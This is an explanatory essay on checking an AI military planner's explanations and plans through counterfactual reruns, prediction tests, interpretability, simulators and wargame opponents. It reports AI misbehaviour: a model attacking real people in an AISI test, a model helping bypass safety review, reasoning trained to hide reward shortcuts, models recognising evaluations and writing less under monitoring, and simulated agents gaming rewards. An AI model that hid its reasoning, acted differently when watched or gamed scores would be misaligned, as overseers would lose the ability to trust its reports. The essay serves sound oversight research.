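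A headquarters can at least work out how much such requirements would reduce its own chance of success. In the planner's model, insisting on the familiar direct road lowers that chance by 18 points, which is a large loss. Requiring a plan that the staff can understand doesn't lower it at all, because a single correction explains the northern road. The staff now understands the plan and has good reason to worry about it, since the whole plan depends on enemy reserves staying at a bridge for 14 hours or more.

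## Testing whether the explanation is true

The convoy staff explain the strange plan by saying that the enemy's reserves will stay at the bridge while the feint lasts. This explanation could be wrong in two ways. The planner may have chosen the northern road for some other reason, which would make the explanation unfaithful. Or the reserves may leave the bridge during the feint, which would make the argument unsound because a premise is false, even if the conclusion follows from the premises.

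An explanation can correctly report the planner's reason even if that reason is false, and it can make a true claim that wasn't the planner's reason. For example, an explanation might say that the planner chose the northern road because the reserves would stay put. The planner may have relied on that assumption, and the assumption may be wrong. Or the reserves would stay put, but the planner chose the road because its simulation wrongly makes slow vehicles hard to spot.

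### When it matters how the planner got there

A sound argument that leaves nothing out justifies a plan, no matter what produced the plan. Suppose the staff establishes that the road will bear loaded trucks, that the fuel trucks can keep up, that the reserves cannot reach the road in time, and that half the escort can beat any other enemy nearby. If nothing else could go wrong and the commander accepted the plan's downsides, the staff could recommend it even if someone had picked it at random. Mathematicians similarly accept a proof that the proof checker Lean has verified, no matter what produced the proof.

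In war, something else can always go wrong. Let $q_i$ be the chance that premise $i$ is false, and $u$ the chance that the convoy fails for a reason nobody has listed. Whether or not these risks are connected,

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4) - u.$$

If the staff is 95% sure of each premise, the chance of success is at least 80% minus $u$. The planner gives the direct road a 70% chance, so the argument favours the northern road only if $u$ is below 10%. This calculation does not use the planner's 88%.

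Faithfulness helps with $u$. If the planner also took account of mines, flooding and enemy aircraft, the staff has some reason to think that the unlisted risks are small. But a paragraph that mentions mines gives the staff such a reason only if mines affected the planner's choice.

The staff also needs a faithful explanation if it doubts the planner's aims. A planner that scores plans only by how many trucks arrive may sacrifice the escort, and an argument about the reserves can be sound without revealing that. A headquarters that intends to use the planner again needs a faithful explanation as well. If an error about slow vehicles led to this plan, the planner will probably send the next convoy on a slow night march too, perhaps with no feint to protect it.

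A model's stated reasons can be unsound, and they may not be what led to its actions. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It is therefore doubtful that a belief in simulated targets led to the attacks. Models from other companies gave similar results.

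A staff can make the same comparison by asking the planner whether shellfire at the bridge would endanger the nearby houses, then checking whether the plan addresses that danger. If the planner answers yes but the plan ignores the houses, the staff can't rely on its good answers to direct questions as a safeguard.

### Changing the facts and running the planner again

The staff can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the planner's inputs and comparing the resulting plans, without looking inside the planner. Changing a fact the explanation relies on should change the plan, and changing a fact described as irrelevant should not.

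The convoy staff already ran one such test when it deleted the assumption that the reserves would stay, and the direct road came out ahead. For a deterministic planning program, one such run is enough. A language model, however, may write a different plan each time from the same input, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a model picks the northern road in 60% of its runs and the direct road in the rest, whatever the staff tells it about the reserves. If the staff runs it once before the change and once after, the model will still switch from the northern road to the direct one 24% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.4$), and the staff would wrongly conclude that the reserves had mattered.

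The remedy is to run each version of the prompt repeatedly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that does this automatically. It looks for odd behaviour by a language model, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to remove that cause and compares 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the software renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, which showed that the names had been causing it. Such an investigation takes five to 15 experiments and costs about $1–2 in fees for the AI models.

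Some of the causes they found would matter to anyone who writes military orders. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight because its standing instructions included being "direct, honest, and bold". A commander who asks for a bold plan may likewise get the feint only because the request included the word "bold".

Suppose that the convoy's planner is a language model, and that its explanation calls moonlight irrelevant and does not mention the commander's wording. The staff might get these results, which are invented:

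| What the staff changes | What the explanation implies | Runs with the northern plan, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 27 |
| The reserves will leave the bridge after four hours | The plan should change | 3 |
| A full moon and not a new one | The plan should stay the same | 8 |
| The word "bold" comes out of the order | The plan should stay the same | 26 |

The claim about the reserves passed the test, but the claim about moonlight failed. Contrary to the explanation, the plan depends on darkness, which is useful to know because anyone can look up the phase of the moon. The wording of the order made no noticeable difference.

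These tests can mislead in either direction. Removing one fact may change nothing when another supports it, as with the drone's and the informer's reports of an empty road, so the staff should remove both. Changing too much at once can make a false explanation look true. A full moon also helps the drivers see, so the planner may have switched routes because it predicted faster driving on the direct road rather than because of enemy observers. Karvonen and colleagues screen out experiments with this kind of confusion, along with behaviour that shifts after any trivial rewording.

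### Predicting the next plan

Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the planner will do in a new case. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets this out in two phases. Let $x$ be the original problem, $y$ the planner's answer, $e$ its explanation and $x'$ a new problem. A reader $P$ makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it:

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x').$$

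The explanation is informative if the predictions made with it are right more often.

Testers can measure how much an explanation teaches officers by comparing how well they predict the planner's choices before and after reading it. Officers who predict 16 of 20 choices in new convoy problems afterward may feel that they understand the planner, but the explanation has taught them a lot only if they could predict far fewer before, such as nine. If they could already predict 15, it has taught them almost nothing.

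Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two phases with people and with AI judges. They altered yes-or-no questions, for example by changing whether a cheetah could outrun a car to whether it could outrun a sports car. They told participants to predict the model's answer, not give their own. Officers will need the same instruction, since many would otherwise write down the route they prefer. The new cases also need variety. If all 20 problems put enemy reserves next to a bridge, an officer can get full marks by predicting a feint every time. Hong and Roth found that the measured benefit of an explanation depended strongly on how they altered the questions, so a staff that tests only easy variations will learn little.

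An explanation that passes all these tests is a good guide to how the planner behaves in cases like those the staff tried. It may still describe the planner's calculation poorly, because two different calculations can give the same plans in all 20 cases. This hardly matters for a decision about one convoy, but it matters more if the headquarters wants to use the planner in a desert after testing it only in forests.

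### What researchers have found about written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like better evidence of how a model arrived at a plan than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the model can use the text as working notes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor through their design choices.

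An Anthropic study from the same year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still influential. The researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have known about the hint.

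Prediction tests give more favourable results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations from every model it examined helped other models predict that model's behaviour. Accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The result held when the model's written reasoning replaced the explanation meant for the user. An explanation can therefore be informative about a planner and still leave a reader wrong about it fairly often. Officers who predict 14 of 20 plans correctly without help would get about 16 right if the explanations corrected a third of their errors.

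The reasoning a model writes before its answer may be no more informative than an explanation it writes afterwards. In Hong and Roth's experiment, step-by-step reasoning improved a strong AI judge's accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, and explanations written afterwards improved it by 16. But the reasoning and explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all old models, and the questions were much easier than a military plan.

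Developers can train models to explain themselves better, though the gains may be narrow. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict the models' answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, results improved by 35 points on questions with planted hints but by only two points on more general ones. A vendor who reports that its planner's explanations mention the planted hints it used has therefore shown little about why the planner chooses its routes.

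Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models on the results of their own experiments. The models learned to predict how changing a prompt would affect their own behaviour, even for types of question not covered in training. But a different model did just as well after training on the same data, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has special access to its own reasons. If that holds for larger models, asking the planner why it chose the northern road is no better than asking another model trained on the planner's record. The team also trained models to write open-ended explanations, which helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

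Training can also accidentally make written reasoning less honest. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high grade without doing the task as intended, much like a simulator exploit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the run was small and did not feed into any model that Google released. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% as training went on, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often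 as before, which is good evidence that the penalty was the cause.

The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was worthwhile. Finding nothing there had become much less reassuring, though. Suppose a staff thinks there is a 30% chance that its plan is a simulator exploit, and the planner's reasoning contains no mention of one. If the planner leaves out a share $s$ of its exploits and never reports one that isn't there, the remaining chance is

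$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{0.3\,s}{0.3\,s + 0.7}.$$

The chance drops to about 5% if $s$ is 11.2%, but only to about 13% if $s$ is 36.4%. A headquarters seldom knows which value of $s$ is closer for its own planner, because that depends on how the developer trained the planner.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

AISI tests new models before their developers release them. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents its results on this question and the developers' own findings. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

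One of those properties is the need to write things down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. The convoy's arithmetic would take that student far less than 40 minutes. A current model could therefore choose the northern road before writing any of its reasoning, and what it then wrote might be an argument for that choice.

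Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A complete operations plan probably takes a lot of reasoning even for the best models, so its written reasoning may be more useful to monitor than the reasoning for a short calculation.

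Models will probably become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, as can models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects the trend to continue. A headquarters that tested its planner's explanations last year should not assume the results apply to the new version.

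### Models that suspect a test

A planner may behave differently in use than it does when the staff test it. That used to be a minor worry, but 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of its runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

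The 96% is how often the thought came up, and the model may have behaved the same way regardless. But even a small difference in behavior would be serious for a military planner, because nearly all of the evidence about it comes from exercises. The convoy staff's reruns may also look like tests to the planner, because the staff first tell it that the reserves will stay and, an hour later, that they will leave after four hours.

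A headquarters can measure part of the effect by running the planner 30 times on a problem described as an exercise and 30 times on the same problem described as a live operation. If the planner proposes the northern road in 27 of the exercise runs but only 12 of the others, its record in exercises is a poor guide to what it would propose in war. If the numbers match, the staff has learned less, because the planner may have treated both versions as exercises.

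### Reading a model's internals

If a planner's explanations are unreliable, an alternative is to examine the computation that produced the plan. Interpretability research tries to do this for neural networks.

Researchers have several tools that translate a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. A sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in ordinary sentences, and an activation oracle answers questions about them. These tools can reveal things the model has not written. Karvonen and colleagues recount a small-scale example of planning, in which a model was completing a rhyming couplet. By the end of the first line, the model already represented a candidate for the last word of the second line, and it then wrote towards that word.

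Explaining a model's choice is harder than listing what the model was representing internally. Karvonen and colleagues tested all three tools by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Opus saw the conversation and, in some trials, could also consult one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for both models studied, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus.

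The tools' output usually covered both the changed detail and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. For the convoy, such a tool might report that the planner's network represented the reserves, the moon and the northern road, and the staff would still have to guess whether the moon affected the choice of road.

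The same kinds of tools have done well at a different task, finding a quirk that someone has secretly trained into a model. Researchers call these tests auditing games. The quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. A headquarters may therefore find these tools more useful for checking whether someone has tampered with its planner than for explaining why the planner sent the trucks north. Developers also use them to look for activations that represent the possibility of being tested when the model's output doesn't mention it. In such cases nobody has a correct answer to compare with, and the developers mostly hedge their conclusions.

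Circuit tracing, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test, comes closer to showing causes because it follows how features influence one another on the way to an output. Anthropic, which developed a leading version, reported in 2025 that it captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short, simple prompts. A person needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words, though AI agents may well have cut that time since. Participants in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment worked from much longer material, about 20 pages of briefing documents. A trace that leaves out most of the computation could also miss the part that determined the route.

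The closest interpretability work to strategic planning is the chess research by Schut and colleagues, but they looked for ideas that recur across many positions, while a military staff needs the reason for one plan, and needs it quickly. Nobody seems to have published a case of extracting the reasons for a complete military plan from a neural network. To try this, a headquarters would also need access to the network's internals, which the vendor of a closed model may refuse.

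### How far the practical limit on explanation holds

Hill and Blair claim that no explanation can convey the full rationale of the most creative plans in time. This looks right for neural networks in late 2026. Interpretability tools recover only parts of the computation, written reasoning may omit the decisive step, and a commander in a hurry could not absorb a full explanation anyway.

They also overstate the difficulty of verifying an explanation's accuracy, calling it very difficult and often impossible. The staff can find out whether the plan depends on the reserves without the full rationale, by changing what the planner is told about them and counting how often the plan changes. At a minute each, the 120 runs in the table above would take two of the convoy's 36 hours, or less if several copies of the planner ran at once. The staff can also check the premises while the planner runs,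 and an engineer's report on the northern road is just as useful if the planner never considered the road's surface.

Hill and Blair are right that a person often cannot tell an accurate explanation from an invented one by reading it. The explanations that misled strong readers in Karvonen's experiment were specific and confident, which is what most people look for in a good briefing. This is a reason to test explanations by experiment. Staff who have no time for experiments, such as an air-defence crew with 40 seconds to act, cannot run a test 30 times and often cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate. Experiments are also of limited use when a plan's advantage is the sum of hundreds of small ones, or when the planner behaves differently in situations that look like a test.

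Most of these problems don't affect the convoy plan. The staff can be fairly confident that the plan depends on the reserves and on darkness, and they can look up how much moonlight to expect. But all 120 runs used the planner's assumptions about the enemy, so they provide no evidence about whether the reserves will stay at the bridge.

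## Testing the plan in simulation and against an opponent

To learn how the convoy would fare if the reserves did something else, the staff needs a test in which the planner no longer decides what the enemy does. A thorough test has four steps. The staff first runs the plan many times in a model other than the one that produced it, then changes the assumptions and runs it again. Next, an opponent looks for the reply that hurts the plan most. Finally, people war-game whatever has survived. It makes sense to save the war game for last because it occupies a room full of officers for hours, while the early steps take computers minutes.

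*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) distinguishes the two main tools, simulators and wargames. A simulator is a fully automated program meant to reproduce the outcome of a battle realistically. A wargame is a largely manual strategy game, with rules and data, that people play to train officers or plan operations. The distinction has become less clear since then because language models now play and umpire wargames.

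### Three hundred runs of the convoy

Suppose the staff borrows a second simulator, enters the amended plan with its fuel trucks and runs it 300 times. Each run draws different breakdowns, wrong turns and chance meetings with patrols. The convoy gets through in 264 runs, or 88%. The 95% interval for a share $\hat{p}$ from $n$ runs is roughly

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.88 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{300}} \approx 0.88 \pm 0.04,$$

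which is about 84% to 92%. The direct road's 70% is far below that range, and the second simulator agrees with the planner, so the case for the northern road looks strong.

But the interval accounts only for random variation between simulator runs. When the staff set up the scenario, they copied in the planner's assumption that the reserves stay at the bridge, so the two programs agree partly because they share that assumption. When someone changes the scenario to let the reserves leave, the convoy gets through in only 120 of 300 runs, or 40%. With the original assumption, 30,000 runs would have narrowed the interval to less than half a percentage point either side of 88% without correcting the error.

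The two results do tell the staff how sure it needs to be. If $w$ is the chance that the reserves stay, the northern road beats the direct one when

$$0.88w + 0.40(1-w) > 0.70, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w > 62.5\%.$$

An intelligence officer can question whether the enemy is that likely to fall for the feint. But the 70% for the direct road is still the planner's own figure and needs the same testing.

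The staff should vary other assumptions too, since nobody knows in advance which ones matter. These results are invented:

| What the staff changes | Successes in 300 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 264 | 88% |
| The trucks average 12 km/h and not 15 | 252 | 84% |
| A full moon | 225 | 75% |
| The reserves leave the bridge | 120 | 40% |

The trucks' speed turns out to matter little, so the staff can stop arguing about it. Some assumptions may do harm only in combination, so a few pairs are also worth testing together.

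A tool from the non-profit research organisation MITRE takes this approach. Schiavone's *Empowering Data-Driven Combat Strategies with High Confidence* describes how planners give it many guesses about a future fight. David Farrell, one of its engineers, says the aim is to find the bounds an answer must fall within, not necessarily a specific answer. For the convoy, that would be "between 40% and 88%, depending mostly on the reserves", which is less reassuring than 88% but much more useful.

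People tend to vary the things they already doubt, but software can also vary things that nobody thought to question. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a system that generates series of altered battles in two military simulators, for example by moving a friendly unit to a new position, to see how planning programs react. A headquarters could test its own planning program on thousands of such battles in peacetime.

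### SCEPTER's fast search and slow checks

DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency, a programme that tests plans in stages. It first uses simplified models to look for "novel and surprising" courses of action, exploring scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at 10,000 to 100,000 times real time. A few of the best plans then go to slower, more detailed simulators that the military already trusts, and to human reviewers.

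At the top speed, 300 runs of the 36-hour convoy operation would take six and a half minutes on one machine, compared with 450 days in real time. The models reach such speeds by simplifying, for instance by letting only nearby units affect each other or by replacing complicated relationships with straight-line approximations.

Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* described the three contractors' methods in 2023. Charles River Analytics combined human rules of thumb with machine learning. Parallax Advanced Research had experts draw a scenario as a flowchart of events, and a retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems ran detailed military simulators and trained a simpler model to imitate their results. BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledged that experts must judge which details are trivial enough to drop.

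A search this fast has a statistical side effect that makes the slower checks essential. Write the fast model's estimate for plan $i$ as

$$\hat{S}_i = S_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the plan's real chance of success and $\varepsilon_i$ is the model's error. Suppose 1,000 different plans all have a real chance of 70%, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of five points. The plan with the highest estimate will then show about 86% on average. It is no better than the other 999, and the search picked it because the model overrated it the most. With a million plans, the winner would show about 94%.

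A second simulator with different errors would bring the winner back down to around 70%. BAE's approach offers less protection, because a model trained to imitate a trusted simulator will tend to reproduce its mistakes. The later check would catch errors introduced by the simplification, but it would miss any that were already in the original simulator.

DARPA acknowledges that people can validate only a limited number of plans, so it is also developing numerical measures of plan quality to narrow the options to a few that people can interpret. Reviewers never see the plans that these measures screen out. If the measures count only the trucks that arrive, for example, reviewers may get five plans that all sacrifice the escort.

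There is little public evidence of how well this works. The 2024 paper by Harradon and colleagues reports a model at the lower end of the speed range, but DARPA does not appear to have published how many of SCEPTER's plans performed well in the trusted simulators or impressed the reviewers. DARPA has continued to invest in the idea. In *SBIR*, a 2025 call for proposals that cites SCEPTER, it requests software that judges plans at 100,000 times real time and is separate from the software that makes them. This separation would let the same software compare plans from several planners. Through *DISCORD*, a programme opened to proposals in May 2026, DARPA seeks a portfolio of very different strategies rather than a single best one, partly so that an enemy cannot predict what the commander will do.

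### How simulator exploits arise and how to expose them

The same selection effect produces simulator exploits, because a learning agent that tries a huge number of actions will probably find any error in the simulation that it can benefit from.

In 2019, OpenAI reported that it had trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The seekers eventually learned to ride a box to the hiders' shelter, because the program let an agent push itself along while holding the box it was standing on. Anyone watching a replay could see that something was wrong, and a rule that agents could move only while standing on the ground would have ended the tactic.

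An agent can also exploit the scoring system even when the simulated physics is correct. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and lost 5 if it was wiped out. Smaller rewards covered individual deaths, and the squad earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy.

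Corbett tried five versions of the training. The three with the highest scores, between 7.75 and 8.66, killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. The only version that destroyed enemies scored 2.04, though its score isn't strictly comparable because it used a somewhat different set of rewards. Still, anyone choosing a squad by score alone would have chosen one that never fought.

Corbett thinks the training settled too early on behaviour that was only locally good. His reward table may explain why. A game could last 5,000 steps, and if the squad made one decision at each step, creeping closer every time would earn up to 10 points. Destroying the enemy unit earned half that maximum and ended the game, so the squad could earn no more points.

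Comparing the score with the outcome exposed this failure and takes almost no effort. Exploits in the physics require other tests, such as watching replays, making small changes to the simulation, or moving the plan to a different simulator. *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether an agent trained in a fast reasoning program could perform comparably to agents trained in StarCraft II and in AFSIM, a detailed simulator used by the US military. The researchers built the same air-combat scenarios in all three programs. Such a comparison can reveal quirks of one program, but not mistakes in the scenario that are repeated in all three.

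The convoy staff has wondered whether the planner's simulation makes slow vehicles too hard to spot. To check, the staff can run the night march at 15 km/h and at 30 km/h in both simulators. If driving slowly helps a lot in the planner's simulation but barely helps in the other, the staff should suspect an exploit and ask someone who has watched a road at night whether slow vehicles are really that hard to spot.

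### How COA-GPT's trial flattered its plans

A test can favour a plan without anyone intending it to. COA-GPT's trial in StarCraft II is instructive because Goecks and Waytowich reported its design in detail.

Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and each plan ran ten times in simulation. The text-only version beat all the earlier learning agents on average score, even before a human corrected its plans. Two rounds of corrections raised the average further and made the results more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% less than a human expert, who played 15 games with a mouse and keyboard. COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units as the learning agents did, but it lost more of its own. The human expert destroyed more enemy units than any of the systems and lost fewer units.

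Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses came from giving each unit one order at the start, while the human and the learning agents could change theirs throughout. That is a fair defence of the plans, but the scoring rule also penalised losses only lightly. A unit earned 10 points for crossing a bridge and lost 10 when it died, so a unit that crossed and died scored the same as one that never moved. In a hypothetical comparison, a plan that gets all 16 friendly units across, destroys 15 enemies and loses 12 units scores 190, while a plan that gets ten across, destroys eight enemies and loses none scores 180.

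The enemy was easy to plan against. The game's built-in program moved the enemy units to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they fired at whatever came within range. Their one aircraft unit flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT also received the exact location of every enemy unit. An enemy like this can't be deceived by a feint or recognize one. If the convoy's reserves were scripted the same way, they would never leave the bridge, and the northern road would look safe even without a feint.

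Together, the two standard corrections given as human feedback told all 16 friendly units where to go or what to attack, so the improvement partly reflects the quality of the researchers' own plan. Because the corrections never varied, the trial cannot show how well the system would do with an officer seeing the problem for the first time.

The 50 runs also provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of the same plan produce similar results, and most of the variation across the 50 runs came from differences between the five plans. Goecks and Waytowich call the enemy in their simulation simplistic and want future simulations to represent enemy commanders' intentions.

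### Letting an opponent look for the best reply

If $S(\pi, e)$ is the chance that plan $\pi$ succeeds when the enemy does $e$, an ordinary simulation reports $S$ for the enemy behaviour that the staff expects. An opponent who searches for the best reply reports

$$\min_{e} S(\pi, e).$$

The northern plan drops from 88% to 40% if moving the reserves is the enemy's best reply. Suppose the same search lowers the direct road's figure from 70% to 55%. The direct road is then safer against a very capable enemy, while the northern road is better against one who is easily deceived.

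Programs have planned for enemy reactions for decades. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) describes CADET, an Army planning aid from the 1990s that turned a commander's sketch into a detailed schedule, estimating the enemy's reactions and planning counteractions as it went. The opponent can now be a program that learns, and it doesn't have to be a good commander overall to defeat a plan. The program that beat KataGo played poor Go by normal standards but had trained specifically to beat KataGo.

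How much the opponent knows can decide the result. An opponent who has read the plan will send the reserves north at once, and no feint can work against such an opponent. Rejecting every plan that fails this test would rule out deception altogether. The staff should run the search once with a fully informed opponent, to learn how much a leak would hurt the plan's chances, and again with an opponent who sees only what enemy scouts could report.

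The second version also shows how late the enemy could discover the feint and still catch the convoy. If the march takes 14 hours without a halt and the reserves need four hours to reach the northern road, reserves that leave within ten hours of the convoy's start can still catch its tail. The staff can then ask whether half an escort could keep up a convincing attack for ten hours. Officers have some experience with that question, and it is much better than asking whether the feint will "work".

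The US Marine Corps is testing an adaptive AI opponent against people. Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the contest would run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, with scenarios that include drone swarms and carrier groups. The opponent, made by the company Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory. According to the Marine Corps announcement, it follows no script and adjusts its strategy during the game. If it proves hard to beat, a headquarters could use a similar program to test its own planner's proposals. However, the tournament will show only how well the opponent plays in one commercial simulation, which may have flaws that a player can exploit.

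### Whether combat models match real battles

All of these tests depend on the simulator resembling war, and the obvious way to check that is to see whether it reproduces battles that have already happened. The best-known attempt uses equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War. If $A$ and $B$ are the strengths of two armies, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which a soldier on each side puts enemies out of action, then

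$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA.$$

In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel applied these equations to the battle of Iwo Jima, and the resulting curve closely followed the daily strength of the American force. But he calculated the two rates from the battle itself, and he had daily figures for only one side. Someone planning the landing would have had to guess the rates. Reproducing a past battle is much easier than predicting a future one, because a modeller who knows the result can adjust the model until it fits.

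Even with an excellent model of losses, the convoy staff could not predict whether an enemy commander will leave a bridge. Nobody can rerun a real battle to see how often it would have turned out the same way. If the convoy gets through, that result is consistent with a plan that had an 88% chance of success or one that had a 40% chance. An analyst would need records of more than thirty comparable convoys to distinguish reliably between 88% and 70%.

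Live training produces far more data than war does. According to Mouat's *AI Opportunities and Problems*, the British Ministry of Defence has kept about 30 years of records from a system that tracks soldiers' positions, movements, shots and hits in exercises. A modeller could use these records to check how often troops hit a moving vehicle. They are a poorer guide to how long frightened drivers in a convoy would keep going under fire, because soldiers in an exercise know they will survive it. Mouat also warns that an AI doesn't detect when its data is bad.

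In practice, developers often settle for weaker checks. The MITRE tool went through peer review and sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output changes when the inputs change. These checks can show that a model behaves sensibly, but not that it is correct. Schiavone writes that validation of the tool is continuing.

Gaps in the model are easier to find than errors if its builders list them. In Corbett's simulator, soldiers could not take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send a few people ahead to scout. He also left weather switched off. He still considers the results useful for estimating movement times and engagement ranges, which seems reasonable. A convoy staff could trust such a simulator's march times and disregard its results for ambushes in a village.

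### Language models as enemy commanders

A scripted enemy is too passive to test a plan well, and few headquarters have a spare team of experts on the other side's generals. Language models offer a cheap substitute. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard and lasted five turns, which covered about a day of game time.

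When Norway tried to board the platform, the model, playing the opponent, sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned crude exports from the Arctic and released staged footage of the boarding. This split the attachés between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. An opponent like this can raise problems that a staff hasn't considered.

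The AI was less convincing as Russia. The attachés and outside experts found it too measured and predictable. It made no nuclear threats, never acted out of wounded pride, and seemed to increase the pressure in steady steps whatever NATO did. Its written rationale tended to describe what a move achieved, not why it chose that move over others. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament.

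Payne's models, by contrast, used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. The games differed in their models, their prompts and the need to produce a winner, among other things, so nobody can say which difference mattered. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports another simulated crisis, in which AI players acted for two nuclear-armed states, and concludes that we don't know where the escalation comes from.

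The main evidence directly comparing models with people is older. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three models that simulated teams of experts in the same game, a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Players could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models were no closer to human behaviour.

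The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their choices. That is a serious weakness in a simulated opponent, because a staff might want to test the feint against a cautious enemy commander and then a rash one. All three models are long obsolete, and current ones may well play a character better. A staff can check in a few minutes by running the simulation with each character and counting how often the reserves leave the bridge. If the counts match, the description probably isn't affecting the model's choices.

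### Language models as umpires

Someone must also decide what each move achieves. In the Prussian wargames of the 1820s, umpires used tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College has drawn on that freer style for a wargame in which language models create the scenarios.

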